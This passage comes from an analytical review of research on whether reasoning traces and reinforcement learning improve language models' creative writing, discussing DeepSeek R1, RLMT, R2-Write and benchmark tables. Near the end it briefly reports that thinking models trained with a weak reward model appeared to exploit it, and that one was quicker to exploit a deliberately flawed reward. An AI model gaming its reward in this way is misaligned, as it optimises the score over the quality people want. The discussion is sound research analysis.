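The theory as stated is wrong about R1, because DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety model did evaluate the reasoning trace, but for harmful content. A weaker version of the theory could still be true. When an attempt scores well, GRPO reinforces its trace as well as its response, and the general prompts in the final stage included creative writing, editing and role-play. R1 would therefore have learned to plan in ways that tended to precede high-scoring stories, even though no reward model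 judged the quality of the plans.

The remaining theory is that the writing improved because DeepSeek tried to make the traces readable. DeepSeek wanted R1 to reason in the first person, in short paragraphs and without formatting, because it expected users to find this more engaging. For many of the general examples in the large SFT round, it prompted V3 to write a trace before the response. The trace had to start from the user's situation and needs, including any the user had not mentioned, and people then checked the results. DeepSeek reports that such traces helped the model interpret requests precisely.

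One of these examples is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace covers a proposed underwater setting and treasure hunt, two possible rhyme schemes, and how to prepare the twist, and is followed by a two-stanza poem. Because R1 was trained on examples like this, it did not have to learn from solving equations that a poem can be planned.

It is hard to say how much these examples improved the stories. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, confirms that R1's non-reasoning examples drew on V3's fine-tuning data. R1 and V3 therefore learned from many of the same stories, which should not explain much of the difference in their style. The added traces and the preference rewards are more plausible sources of the difference, and both involved training on writing. Having readers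 compare stories from Dev2, Dev3 and the final R1 could help separate their effects.

### Small models trained on mathematics

A cleaner experiment is to train a base model only on mathematics. The SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained this way, using reinforcement learning without SFT. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B alongside three other models that they describe as trained on mathematics. Those three were trained by distillation, two of them also on a good deal of other material.

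The table compares these models with the base models and the ordinary instruction-tuned ("Instruct") versions. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100. The creative writing test is from EQ-Bench.

| Model | Starting point and training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
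| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, distillation | 15.8 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distillation from R1 | −29.8 | 16.2 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | −87.6 | 1.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary training | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, distillation from R1 | −10.2 | 23.8 | 60.0 |

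(The scores come from two separate tables in the paper. Four of the researchers' own models appear in both with identical scores, so the judges and settings were presumably the same.)

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from mathematics does not carry over well to open-ended tasks. This fits the WildBench scores, where all four mathematics-trained models fell below the Instruct model of the same family, but not the creative writing scores, where three of the four were above it.

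SimpleRL-Zoo is the most informative of the four because it had no training on stories, essays or chat after the base stage. It gained 14 points over its base model in creative writing and about 71 on WildBench. These gains are surprisingly large for training that rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems.

The improvement may come from learning to address the request and then stop. Reinforcement learning on mathematics discourages a base model's tendency to continue the prompt and run on past the end, because a model that drifts away from the question or never reaches an answer gets no reward. A model that has learned to address the request and finish will score far better on almost any test, including one for stories, even if it has learned nothing about fiction. Another result from Bhaskar and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained the same base model to produce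 well-liked responses without thinking first, its creative writing score rose to 50.7, slightly below SimpleRL-Zoo's. If rewards for correct mathematical answers and rewards for pleasing text lead to about the same score, the gain probably comes from something that both kinds of training teach.

The effect may also depend on the base model. When reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base version of Olmo 3, the trained model's stories won only about 50% of comparisons against the base version's.

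SimpleRL-Zoo's lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much less impressive. It is 3.4 points on a test with 32 prompts and an LLM judge, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the weakest writer of the ordinary models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. Mathematics training seems to have brought the base model to about the same level in creative writing as ordinary training did, but left it well behind on the broader range of requests in WildBench.

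The distilled models' results are harder to interpret. OpenThinker2-7B beat the Instruct model it started from by almost 19 points in creative writing, the largest difference of this kind in the table. But it may have learned the vocabulary and sentence rhythms of the stronger model that generated its training data, along with the reasoning. If so, a judge that favors the stronger model's style would also give higher scores to the imitation.

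DeepSeek trained the two R1-Distill models on the same 800,000 examples as Dev3, about 178,000 of which covered general requests such as creative writing and role-play, so neither is really a mathematics model. The general examples may explain much of the Llama version's score of 60.0. The Qwen version was trained on them too but scored only 40.1, perhaps because it started from a base model already specialised in mathematics.

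### What happens to a model's other abilities

Writing also depends on abilities that are easier to test, such as following instructions and keeping track of facts. If mathematics training damages these abilities, a model's essays and stories will probably get worse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 reasoning models for such damage.

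They used four tests that need little reasoning. CoQA tests whether the model can answer a series of questions about a passage, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time (how long things take and in what order they happen). IFEval checks whether the model follows precise instructions, and HaluEval checks whether it recognises made-up facts. None of them tests creative writing, and all have right answers.

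To compare models with different strengths, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting model's score. A positive index means the model improved on the other tasks as well as in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse on the other tasks.

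Training method predicted the index better than model size or family did. All nine published models trained by SFT had negative scores on the four tests, from −3.1 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to about −166 for S1.1-7B. Five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had positive scores, including SimpleRL models based on Qwen (11.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 76.6 for the 14-billion one) and on Llama (76.1). The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8.

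This survey has a serious confounder. Most of the SFT models were trained from Instruct models, which could already follow instructions and could lose some of that ability, while all the reinforcement learning models were trained from base models, which had more room to improve. Part of the contrast could come from these starting points rather than the training method.

Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment avoids this problem. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They trained two others by SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, written in thinking mode for one copy and in non-thinking mode for the other.

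| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | SFT, thinking mode | SFT, non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Transferability index | – | 29.3 | −41.2 | −250.2 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all four non-reasoning tests, while both SFT models got worse on all four. The most relevant drop for writing was on IFEval, where both SFT models fell from about 69% to about 42%, so they would often have missed a word limit or a required format.

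The index can be misleading. The SFT model that imitated non-thinking solutions has by far the worst index, although it lost less on the four tests than the other SFT model. Its mathematics hardly improved, and the formula divides by that small gain. Relative gains also give a lot of weight to tests on which the base model did badly. CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, accounts for almost 90% of the reinforcement learning model's positive index, while the model gained less than one point on IFEval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved the model's other abilities, but much weaker evidence that it improved them.

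To find out why the two methods differed, Huan and colleagues measured how far each had moved the model from its base version. They started with representations, the numbers inside the network that encode a text as the model processes it. They reduced these to two dimensions and measured how far the average position shifted. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 and 21.4 for the two SFT models. On non-reasoning tasks, it was 36.9 for reinforcement learning, 38.2 for SFT on thinking traces and 113.7 for SFT on non-thinking solutions.

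These figures explain less than Huan and colleagues suggest. On non-reasoning tasks, the representations of the reinforcement learning model and the SFT model trained on thinking traces shifted by almost the same amount, but the reinforcement learning model improved while the SFT model got much worse, so the size of the shift evidently doesn't determine whether a model keeps its abilities.

The contrast was clearer in word choice, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as their predictions differ. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 for reinforcement learning and 0.283 for SFT on non-thinking solutions. This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, while SFT in this case used text from another model.

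The settings also favoured small changes under reinforcement learning. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was one fiftieth of the rate for SFT. SFT might have done less damage at a lower learning rate, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from their settings rather than their learning signals.

One prompt in the analysis is a small open-ended writing task, an email telling one's boss that one is quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. Huan and colleagues searched each model's output for tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 after reinforcement learning, including the brackets and the word "formally", and 158 after SFT, many of them words for thinking aloud, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The count shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed how the model approached the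 email, but it doesn't measure which email a reader would rather send.

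## Does thinking before writing help a model that is already trained?

The experiments above compared models with different training. Switching one model between thinking and non-thinking mode doesn't change its weights, so any consistent difference in the writing must come from the thinking trace.

The switch is part of the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's request. A pair of tags normally encloses the trace. In non-thinking mode, the template already contains both tags with nothing between them, so the model starts the response immediately (*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, 2026).

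In both modes, the model chooses each token on the basis of the request and every token before it. A trace can therefore affect a story only by giving the model more text to build on, such as an outline, a list of images or a reminder of the word limit. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a model trained to use both modes may carry habits from one into the other.)

### Small gains in writing, large gains in mathematics

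*R2-Write* begins with a pilot study of three pairs of models. The researchers tested each pair on WritingBench, where most tasks involve writing working documents, and on HelloBench, which covers long responses such as summaries, open-ended answers and continuations of a text. They also gave the models two mathematics tests and averaged the scores over 16 attempts.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1-0528 |
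|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) |
| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11.1%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+10.5%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 → 67.3 (+221.5%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200.4%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99.3%) |

Only the Qwen3-8B pair shares weights. The two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B are separate models, as are the two from DeepSeek, so the differences within those pairs reflect training as well as thinking.

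The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because a score of 71.2 can't triple the way a score of 20.9 can. The contrast is still very large under a fairer measure, the share of the gap to a perfect score that thinking closed. For Qwen3-8B, thinking closed 59% of the gap on AIME 2025 and 73% on MATH-500, but only 2% on WritingBench and 1% on HelloBench.

All six differences in writing scores favour thinking, but each is smaller than one point, and the study gives no margins of error. Language models scored both writing tests and may have missed improvements that readers would notice, although they did score Qwen3-8B 12 points higher on WritingBench after the researchers later trained it to revise its drafts. An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out, for example if thinking improves legal briefs but makes poems worse.

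### Plans without revisions

To find out why thinking did so little for writing, the researchers compared traces from MATH-500 with traces from WritingBench. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for five kinds of step:

- verification, or checking a result (for example, that a story is in the first person and under 500 words)
- backtracking, or noticing a mistake and trying something else
- subgoal setting, or dividing the task into parts
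- backward chaining, or starting from the desired result and working out what it requires
- summarisation, or taking stock of what is done and what remains

Claude also judged whether each step helped the model reach the right answer or, for writing, a response that met the scoring criteria.

On MATH-500, verification and backtracking contributed a lot to correct answers. In their WritingBench traces, the models mostly set subgoals, deciding what each part of the text should contain before writing it, and did very little verification or backtracking.

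One possible explanation is that a model can revise only in the trace, because it can't change a response once it has started writing it. In mathematics, the trace often contains a complete attempt at the problem, which the model can check and replace. If a writing trace contains only an outline, the model has no draft to check, so the user receives a first draft.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with similar ordinary models on reasoning tests. The thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for the ordinary models. On MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, both kinds of model planned about equally often. If thinking models mainly add self-correction, and their traces for writing tasks contain little of it, then those traces mostly provide a plan the model could have made anyway.

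The trace analysis doesn't prove this explanation. Claude supplied the labels and judged which steps helped by reading the traces. The researchers didn't test those judgments by removing a step and regenerating the response without it. Claude's judgments are also less reliable for writing, where it had scoring criteria to consult instead of a known answer.

Even if the labels are right, a lack of revision may not be what limits the quality of the writing. A model that can't recognise a dull scene won't improve it by checking more often. Researchers could test this by having the same model outline a story in one condition and draft, criticise and rewrite it in another, then asking readers who don't know which is which to compare the results. *R2-Write* instead trained models to revise, which changes the weights as well as the trace.

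### Does thinking help a model read a story?

A model has to read its work well before it can revise it. Several studies have tested whether thinking helps models understand literature, which gives only indirect evidence about writing.

In *LitVISTA*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models chapters of English fiction with the events already marked. The models had to decide whether each event moved the plot forward, elaborated on the current moment or paused the action, and then link it to the event it depended on. An overall score from 0 to 1 combined performance on the two tasks.

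Thinking lowered the overall score in five of the ten pairs of models and raised it in the other five. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.20 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.40 to 0.26, while GPT-5.1 rose from 0.08 to 0.36. GPT-5.1 became far better at linking events (0.05 to 0.68) but slightly worse at identifying their roles (0.30 to 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on had the highest overall score, 0.52.

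Lu and colleagues suggest that thinking makes a model focus on narrow chains of cause and effect and neglect pacing and tension. The results are too noisy to establish that. The test set is about a tenth of a 100-work collection, and the human annotators' agreement on the roles of events was only 0.49 before they resolved their differences.

Thinking helped more clearly on other reading tests. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic* (2026), which tests how well models understand modern Chinese poetry, thinking raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score by 18.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 11.2. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) had a Qwen3-8B model rate stories with and without a reasoning trace. On the 4,350 stories it rated both ways, agreement with the reference ratings was 0.49 with the trace and 0.45 without. But for another 644 stories, the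 model could finish its review only without the trace.

Thinking can therefore make a model a somewhat better reader, at least on some tests. This makes it more plausible that a model could find faults in its own draft if it wrote one in its reasoning trace.

### What people vote for

Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, has a separate ranking for creative writing based on its users' votes. The 22 November 2026 version has 425 entries and lists some models twice, once with a reasoning setting and once without.

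| Model | Rank with reasoning | Rank without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 120 | 141 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 | 157 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 104 |
| Grok 4.1 | 85 | 80 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 148 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 132 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 134 | 102 |
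| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 147 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113 | 140 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 206 | 185 |

(The table leaves out families such as Qwen3-235B, whose thinking and ordinary versions are separate models. An entry without a reasoning label may also still reason a little, especially in the case of GPT-5.1.)

The reasoning entry ranks higher in nine of the 15 pairs. This is weak evidence of a general benefit, since 15 coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 30% of the time. The effect seems to vary by developer, with the reasoning entry ranking higher for six of the seven Claude models but only three of the eight others. The direction can change even within one family, as it does between DeepSeek-V3.1 and the later V3.1-Terminus.

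Ranks also make small differences look large. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 1,489 with reasoning and 1,482 without, a seven-point lead, which corresponds to winning about 51% of direct comparisons. If the other gaps are similar, most users would rarely notice which setting they were using.

The ten highest entries all use a reasoning setting, but this isn't necessarily stronger evidence that thinking helps. These models are among the most capable available and might lead the ranking without a reasoning trace too. Opus 4.7 still ranks 15th without one.

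### More original ideas, but fewer of them

Brainstorming allows a more precise comparison because researchers can count the ideas and score each one. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request ten ways and collected 100 responses from each model to each wording. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5.

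The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.119 points higher for originality than the ordinary version, a gain of 3.4% (from roughly 3.5 to 3.6). But it averaged 30.1 ideas per response, compared with 48.3 for the ordinary version.

Haase and colleagues suggest that the thinking version discards its weaker ideas before it responds. That would raise the average even if its best ideas were no better. This might suit someone who needs a short list, but a person looking for one brilliant idea might prefer the other version's longer list. Comparing the two versions' best ideas would help show whether thinking improves them, but the study doesn't do this.

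Longer ideas tended to receive higher scores, but length does not explain the thinking version's advantage. When Haase and colleagues adjusted for length, the thinking version rose from sixth to third among the 12 models. The result still comes from one everyday object and one automatic scorer, and the two versions may differ in more than the thinking trace.

Thinking doesn't generally reduce the number of ideas either. Gemini 3 Pro, another thinking model, produced the fewest ideas (13.7 on average) and the most original ones. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the study also classes as thinking models, averaged more than 150.

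Asking a model to reason differs from using a trained thinking mode. One of the ten prompts told the models to think step by step about the bottle's physical features, how to modify it and where it might be useful, but this did not significantly improve originality. Telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet worked much better for several models, so a change of wording can help more than a reasoning trace.

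### Short, expressive writing

If reasoning traces mainly supply plans, they should help least with writing that needs little planning, such as a line of dialogue or a joke. Research on role-play partly supports this.

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 17 ordinary models on six benchmarks. Each model responded either directly or after an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on the other two.

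In one example, GPT-4 Turbo plays Captain Jack Sparrow, and someone tells him that his boat is gone. When the model responds directly, Sparrow insists that the ship is "temporarily misplaced". When it reasons first, he announces that he will steal her back, which is sensible but less lively.

The benchmarks measure different things, though. Of the four where scores fell, one is a multiple-choice test about characters' motives, and another consists largely of multiple-choice questions. A third compares the model's wording with a reference line for Harry Potter, although a good reply could use different words. Only the fourth, CharacterEval, uses a reward model to score how well the response portrays the character. RoleBench, one of the two where reasoning helped, also compares the wording of the model's written responses with reference texts. So the evidence about writing in character is more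 mixed than the four-to-two count suggests.

To explain the losses, Feng and colleagues examined cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse after reasoning. They identified two problems. In "attention diversion", the model divides its effort between solving a problem and playing its character. In "linguistic style drift", the orderly, formal language of the reasoning carries over into the character's speech. They examined only failures, so the cases don't show how often these problems occur.

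Feng and colleagues also found that models trained to reason, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were generally poor at role-play. These were early models, and comparing them with models not trained to reason doesn't separate the effects of thinking from those of training.

The style of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. *Thinking in Character* (2025) argues that a character may need careful logic when analysing a problem but an emotional inner monologue when remembering the past. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) gave models thoughts written as the character's own, and performance rose on every role-playing task it tested. The gains were moderate for knowledge and tone and larger for decisions and motives. One of the tasks was the multiple-choice test of motives on which Feng and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning tended to hurt performance. Their study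 used different methods, but together the two results suggest that reasoning as the character can help on tasks where ordinary reasoning hurts.

Humour seems to gain little from ordinary reasoning. *HumorGen* (2026) summarises several earlier studies in which step-by-step reasoning suited jokes badly, because jokes depend on incongruity and unexpected associations. The paper also cites an experiment in which 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated 25 templates, but this isn't evidence against reasoning, since ChatGPT was responding to a plain request.

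*HUMORCHAIN* (2025) tested ways of getting a model to write funny captions for images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not substantially improve the captions, and neither did giving the model examples or a theory of humour. Dividing the work into stages and adding a separate model trained to reject unfunny captions worked better. This filter increased the share of captions that people found funny from 45% to 67%. Much of the benefit therefore came from judging finished captions, which resembles the checking that *R2-Write* rarely found in writing traces.

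### Long and constrained writing

Length alone doesn't seem to be enough for thinking to make much difference, even though longer pieces offer more to plan. WritingBench and HelloBench both include many long pieces, and thinking hardly changed scores on either. Constraints may matter more than length, because a model can check whether it has met them.

Rhymed verse is a good example. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked three models for Modern Greek poems with specified types of rhyme, some of them very demanding. Each model first wrote 26 poems without help. It then repeated the task with a program that checked the stress and sounds of each rhyme and reported any errors, with up to 15 attempts allowed.

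| Model | Valid poems without the checker | Valid poems with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 34.6% |

Some of the gain comes from having more attempts. If a model had a 3.8% chance of success each time, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one valid poem about 44% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much better, so the feedback probably helped too. In one case, GPT-4o rhymed two words with the stress on the wrong syllable and corrected the pair after the program flagged the error.

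Thinking would presumably help less than the program did, because the model has to judge the rhymes itself. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina also had eight models identify types of Greek rhyme. Asking them to reason first improved the accuracy of three models, lowered that of four and left one unchanged. GPT-4o rose from 7.7% to 50.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 53.8% to 46.2%. A model that can't reliably recognise the required rhyme may reject a good line during revision or keep a bad one.

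A model can also work out part of a rhyme without writing anything down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined the internal activity of models as they completed rhyming couplets. The larger models detect that the second line is nearing its end and retrieve, from the end of the first line, the sound that the next word must match. For a simple couplet, a written list of rhymes may therefore duplicate what the model already does internally.

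Smaller models seem to choose a rhyming word only just before writing it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) changed the internal activity of several open models at different points in a poem. Changes at the line break, where a model might plan the coming rhyme, had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines. Changes just before the rhyming word could change the rhyme. The experiment can't rule out a plan that its tools did not detect, and larger models may behave differently.

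If small models do improvise their rhymes, a written trace should help them more than large ones, because it would let them choose the rhyming words first and build each line towards them. A researcher could test this by having models of several sizes write couplets with and without a trace, then counting the true rhymes. Readers should also be asked which poems they prefer, because a count would not detect lines that rhyme correctly but sound forced.

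## What happens when thinking is trained with rewards for open-ended responses?

Turning thinking on adds little to most models' writing, perhaps partly because developers trained the models to reason mainly on problems with right answers. Developers could also train a model to think about stories, emails and travel plans by basing its reward on how much people would like the response.

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes an early version of this called Thought Preference Optimization. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write down its thoughts and then respond, and collected eight attempts at each request. A judge that saw only the responses picked the best and the worst, and DPO then trained the model on those two complete attempts, thoughts included. They repeated this for up to four rounds and trained a second copy the same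 way without thoughts. The model had to learn to make use of its thoughts. Before training, asking for them lowered its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 24.9 to 16.4. The thinking copy was still behind after one round (31.0 against 37.6), but led by 52.5 to 45.2 after three and by 50.8 to 48.4 after four.

### The RLMT experiment

Bhaskar and colleagues developed the idea into RLMT, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. They used the base and Instruct versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. None of these four models wrote traces in the right format, so most runs began with a "warm start", a round of SFT on about 6,000 requests with responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google doesn't reveal Gemini's own reasoning, so the researchers asked it to write a plan before each response and used these plans as the traces.

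The reinforcement learning used about 7,500 requests real users had sent to a chatbot. The main runs used GRPO, with the model making eight attempts at each request and a reward model called Skywork scoring the final responses. A run took only about 120 steps. The researchers also tried DPO, with pairs chosen from the model's own responses, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward across the attempts.

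For each thinking model, the researchers trained a non-thinking counterpart with the same requests, Gemini responses and reward model. They deleted the plans from the counterpart's SFT examples and had it respond immediately, so any consistent difference between the two models should come from thinking. However, Gemini had still planned the responses that the counterpart imitated, so the counterpart may have benefited indirectly from that planning. The paper covers 40 training runs in total.

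The table shows the scores after GRPO. The chat score is the average of WildBench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHardV2. The creative writing scores come from the EQ-Bench test, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Starting model | Chat, non-thinking | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, non-thinking | Creative writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
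| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

The thinking model scored higher on chat in every pair. The paper's summary reports gains of three to seven points, while the averages in the table differ by 3.3 to 8.2. On creative writing, the thinking model scored 0.7 to 4.8 points higher in three pairs but 3.3 points lower in the other.

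The best thinking model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 84.3 on writing, compared with 77.8 for GPT-4o and 90.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is high for a model of its size, but thinking can't be the reason, since a non-thinking model scored 84.2.

### Did reinforcement learning make thinking more useful for writing?

The final scores combine the effects of imitating Gemini's plans and of reinforcement learning. Comparing each pair of twins before and after reinforcement learning can separate the two. Bhaskar and colleagues don't make this comparison, but they publish the scores it needs. The table below uses those scores to calculate the thinking model's creative writing score minus its twin's.

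| Starting model | After SFT only | After GRPO | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | −3.3 | +10.6 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.6 | +4.8 | +7.5 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +5.6 | +3.0 | +5.4 | +2.4 |
| Average | +3.3 | +1.3 | +6.4 | +1.6 |

With GRPO, the advantage of thinking grew for only one of the four models, by half a point. Across all three algorithms, it grew in four of the 12 combinations of model and algorithm. The average advantage was 3.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.1 after.

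Reinforcement learning improved writing scores in 21 of the 24 runs. The average gain was 4.3 points for the thinking models and 4.5 for their non-thinking counterparts, so rewarding well-liked responses helped about equally with and without thinking. The thinking models already had most of their advantage in creative writing after learning to imitate Gemini's plans, before reinforcement learning began.

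Some of the results behind these averages are erratic. The largest advantage, 10.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, arose partly because the non-thinking version's score fell from 75.2 to 71.3. With GRPO, the non-thinking version's score rose to 84.2. Bhaskar and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of a three-point gap is due to chance. The highest scores may also have had less room to rise, but this can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B's writing got worse under GRPO both with and without thinking.

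The same calculation gives a more favourable result for chat. GRPO raised the advantage of thinking from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the advantage fell from 4.4 to 3.3 and from 6.8 to 3.7 for the two base models. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to think more usefully about open-ended requests. It may have failed to do this for stories because general reward models can barely predict which of two competent pieces of creative writing people prefer, and so give a model little guidance on how to plan one.

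### How much came from imitating Gemini

The warm start improved creative writing far more than reinforcement learning did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.0 before this training. After SFT on the Gemini responses, it scored 78.5 without plans and 78.7 with them, and GRPO then added another five or six points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 49.8 to 65.4 without plans and 71.0 with them. Some of this gain could be bias in the scoring, if GPT-4.1 gives higher scores to Gemini's style.

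To check whether the results depended on Gemini, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4.1-mini as the teacher. The thinking model led in creative writing by 72.9 to 67.7 after SFT, but by only 82.8 to 82.1 after GRPO. Its lead on chat shrank less, from 5.4 points after SFT to 3.5 after GRPO.

The researchers also trained the two base models without a warm start, giving them only a short instruction to plan first. They call these models "Zero", after DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

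| Model | Chat, non-thinking | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, non-thinking | Creative writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | −28.4 | −28.7 | 30.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO only | 9.8 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | −19.8 | −20.8 | 39.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO only | 23.5 | 29.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Here the models had no plans to imitate, so anything they learned about planning came from the reward. Thinking didn't help with chat at first, but by the end both models scored more than five points higher with it than without it. In creative writing, Qwen with thinking went from 2.4 points behind to 3.3 ahead, while Llama's advantage from thinking stayed at about 1.5. This is the best evidence in the paper that rewarding only the response can teach a model to plan its writing, but the effect is small and comes from one pair of runs.

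The Zero models also score far lower in creative writing than the warm-started ones. The thinking Llama scored 49.0 without a warm start and 80.9 with one. The Zero version beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat (15.6 against 10.1) but not in creative writing (49.0 against 55.0). The thinking Zero Qwen scored 54.0 in creative writing, barely above the 53.2 that SimpleRL-Zoo reached with mathematics training alone.

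(The choice of algorithm mattered a lot without a warm start. PPO worked about as well as GRPO for Llama but had almost no effect on Qwen, and DPO barely improved Llama.)

### What the reward model contributed

To see how much the results depended on the reward model, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs on warm-started Llama-3.1-8B with two other reward models, the weaker ArmoRM and a newer version of Skywork.

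| Reward model | Chat, non-thinking | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, non-thinking | Creative writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 7.1 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 71.2 | 63.3 |
| Skywork, main version | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Skywork, newer version | 33.1 | 39.0 | 82.2 | 80.4 |

With ArmoRM as the reward model, creative writing scores fell below their level before reinforcement learning, by 4 points without thinking and by almost 12 with it. One explanation is that planning helps a model work out what the reward model scores highly, which does harm when the reward model rewards the wrong things. In another test, the thinking model was also quicker to exploit a deliberately flawed reward.

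With all three reward models, the thinking model did better on chat and worse in creative writing than the model without thinking. A better reward model reduced the loss in creative writing but didn't remove it. Thought Preference Optimization also got its best AlpacaEval results with rewards from ArmoRM. In the RLMT runs with ArmoRM, the thinking model again scored much higher on AlpacaEval, 43.3 to 30.9, but its stories got much worse, so a higher AlpacaEval score doesn't guarantee better fiction.

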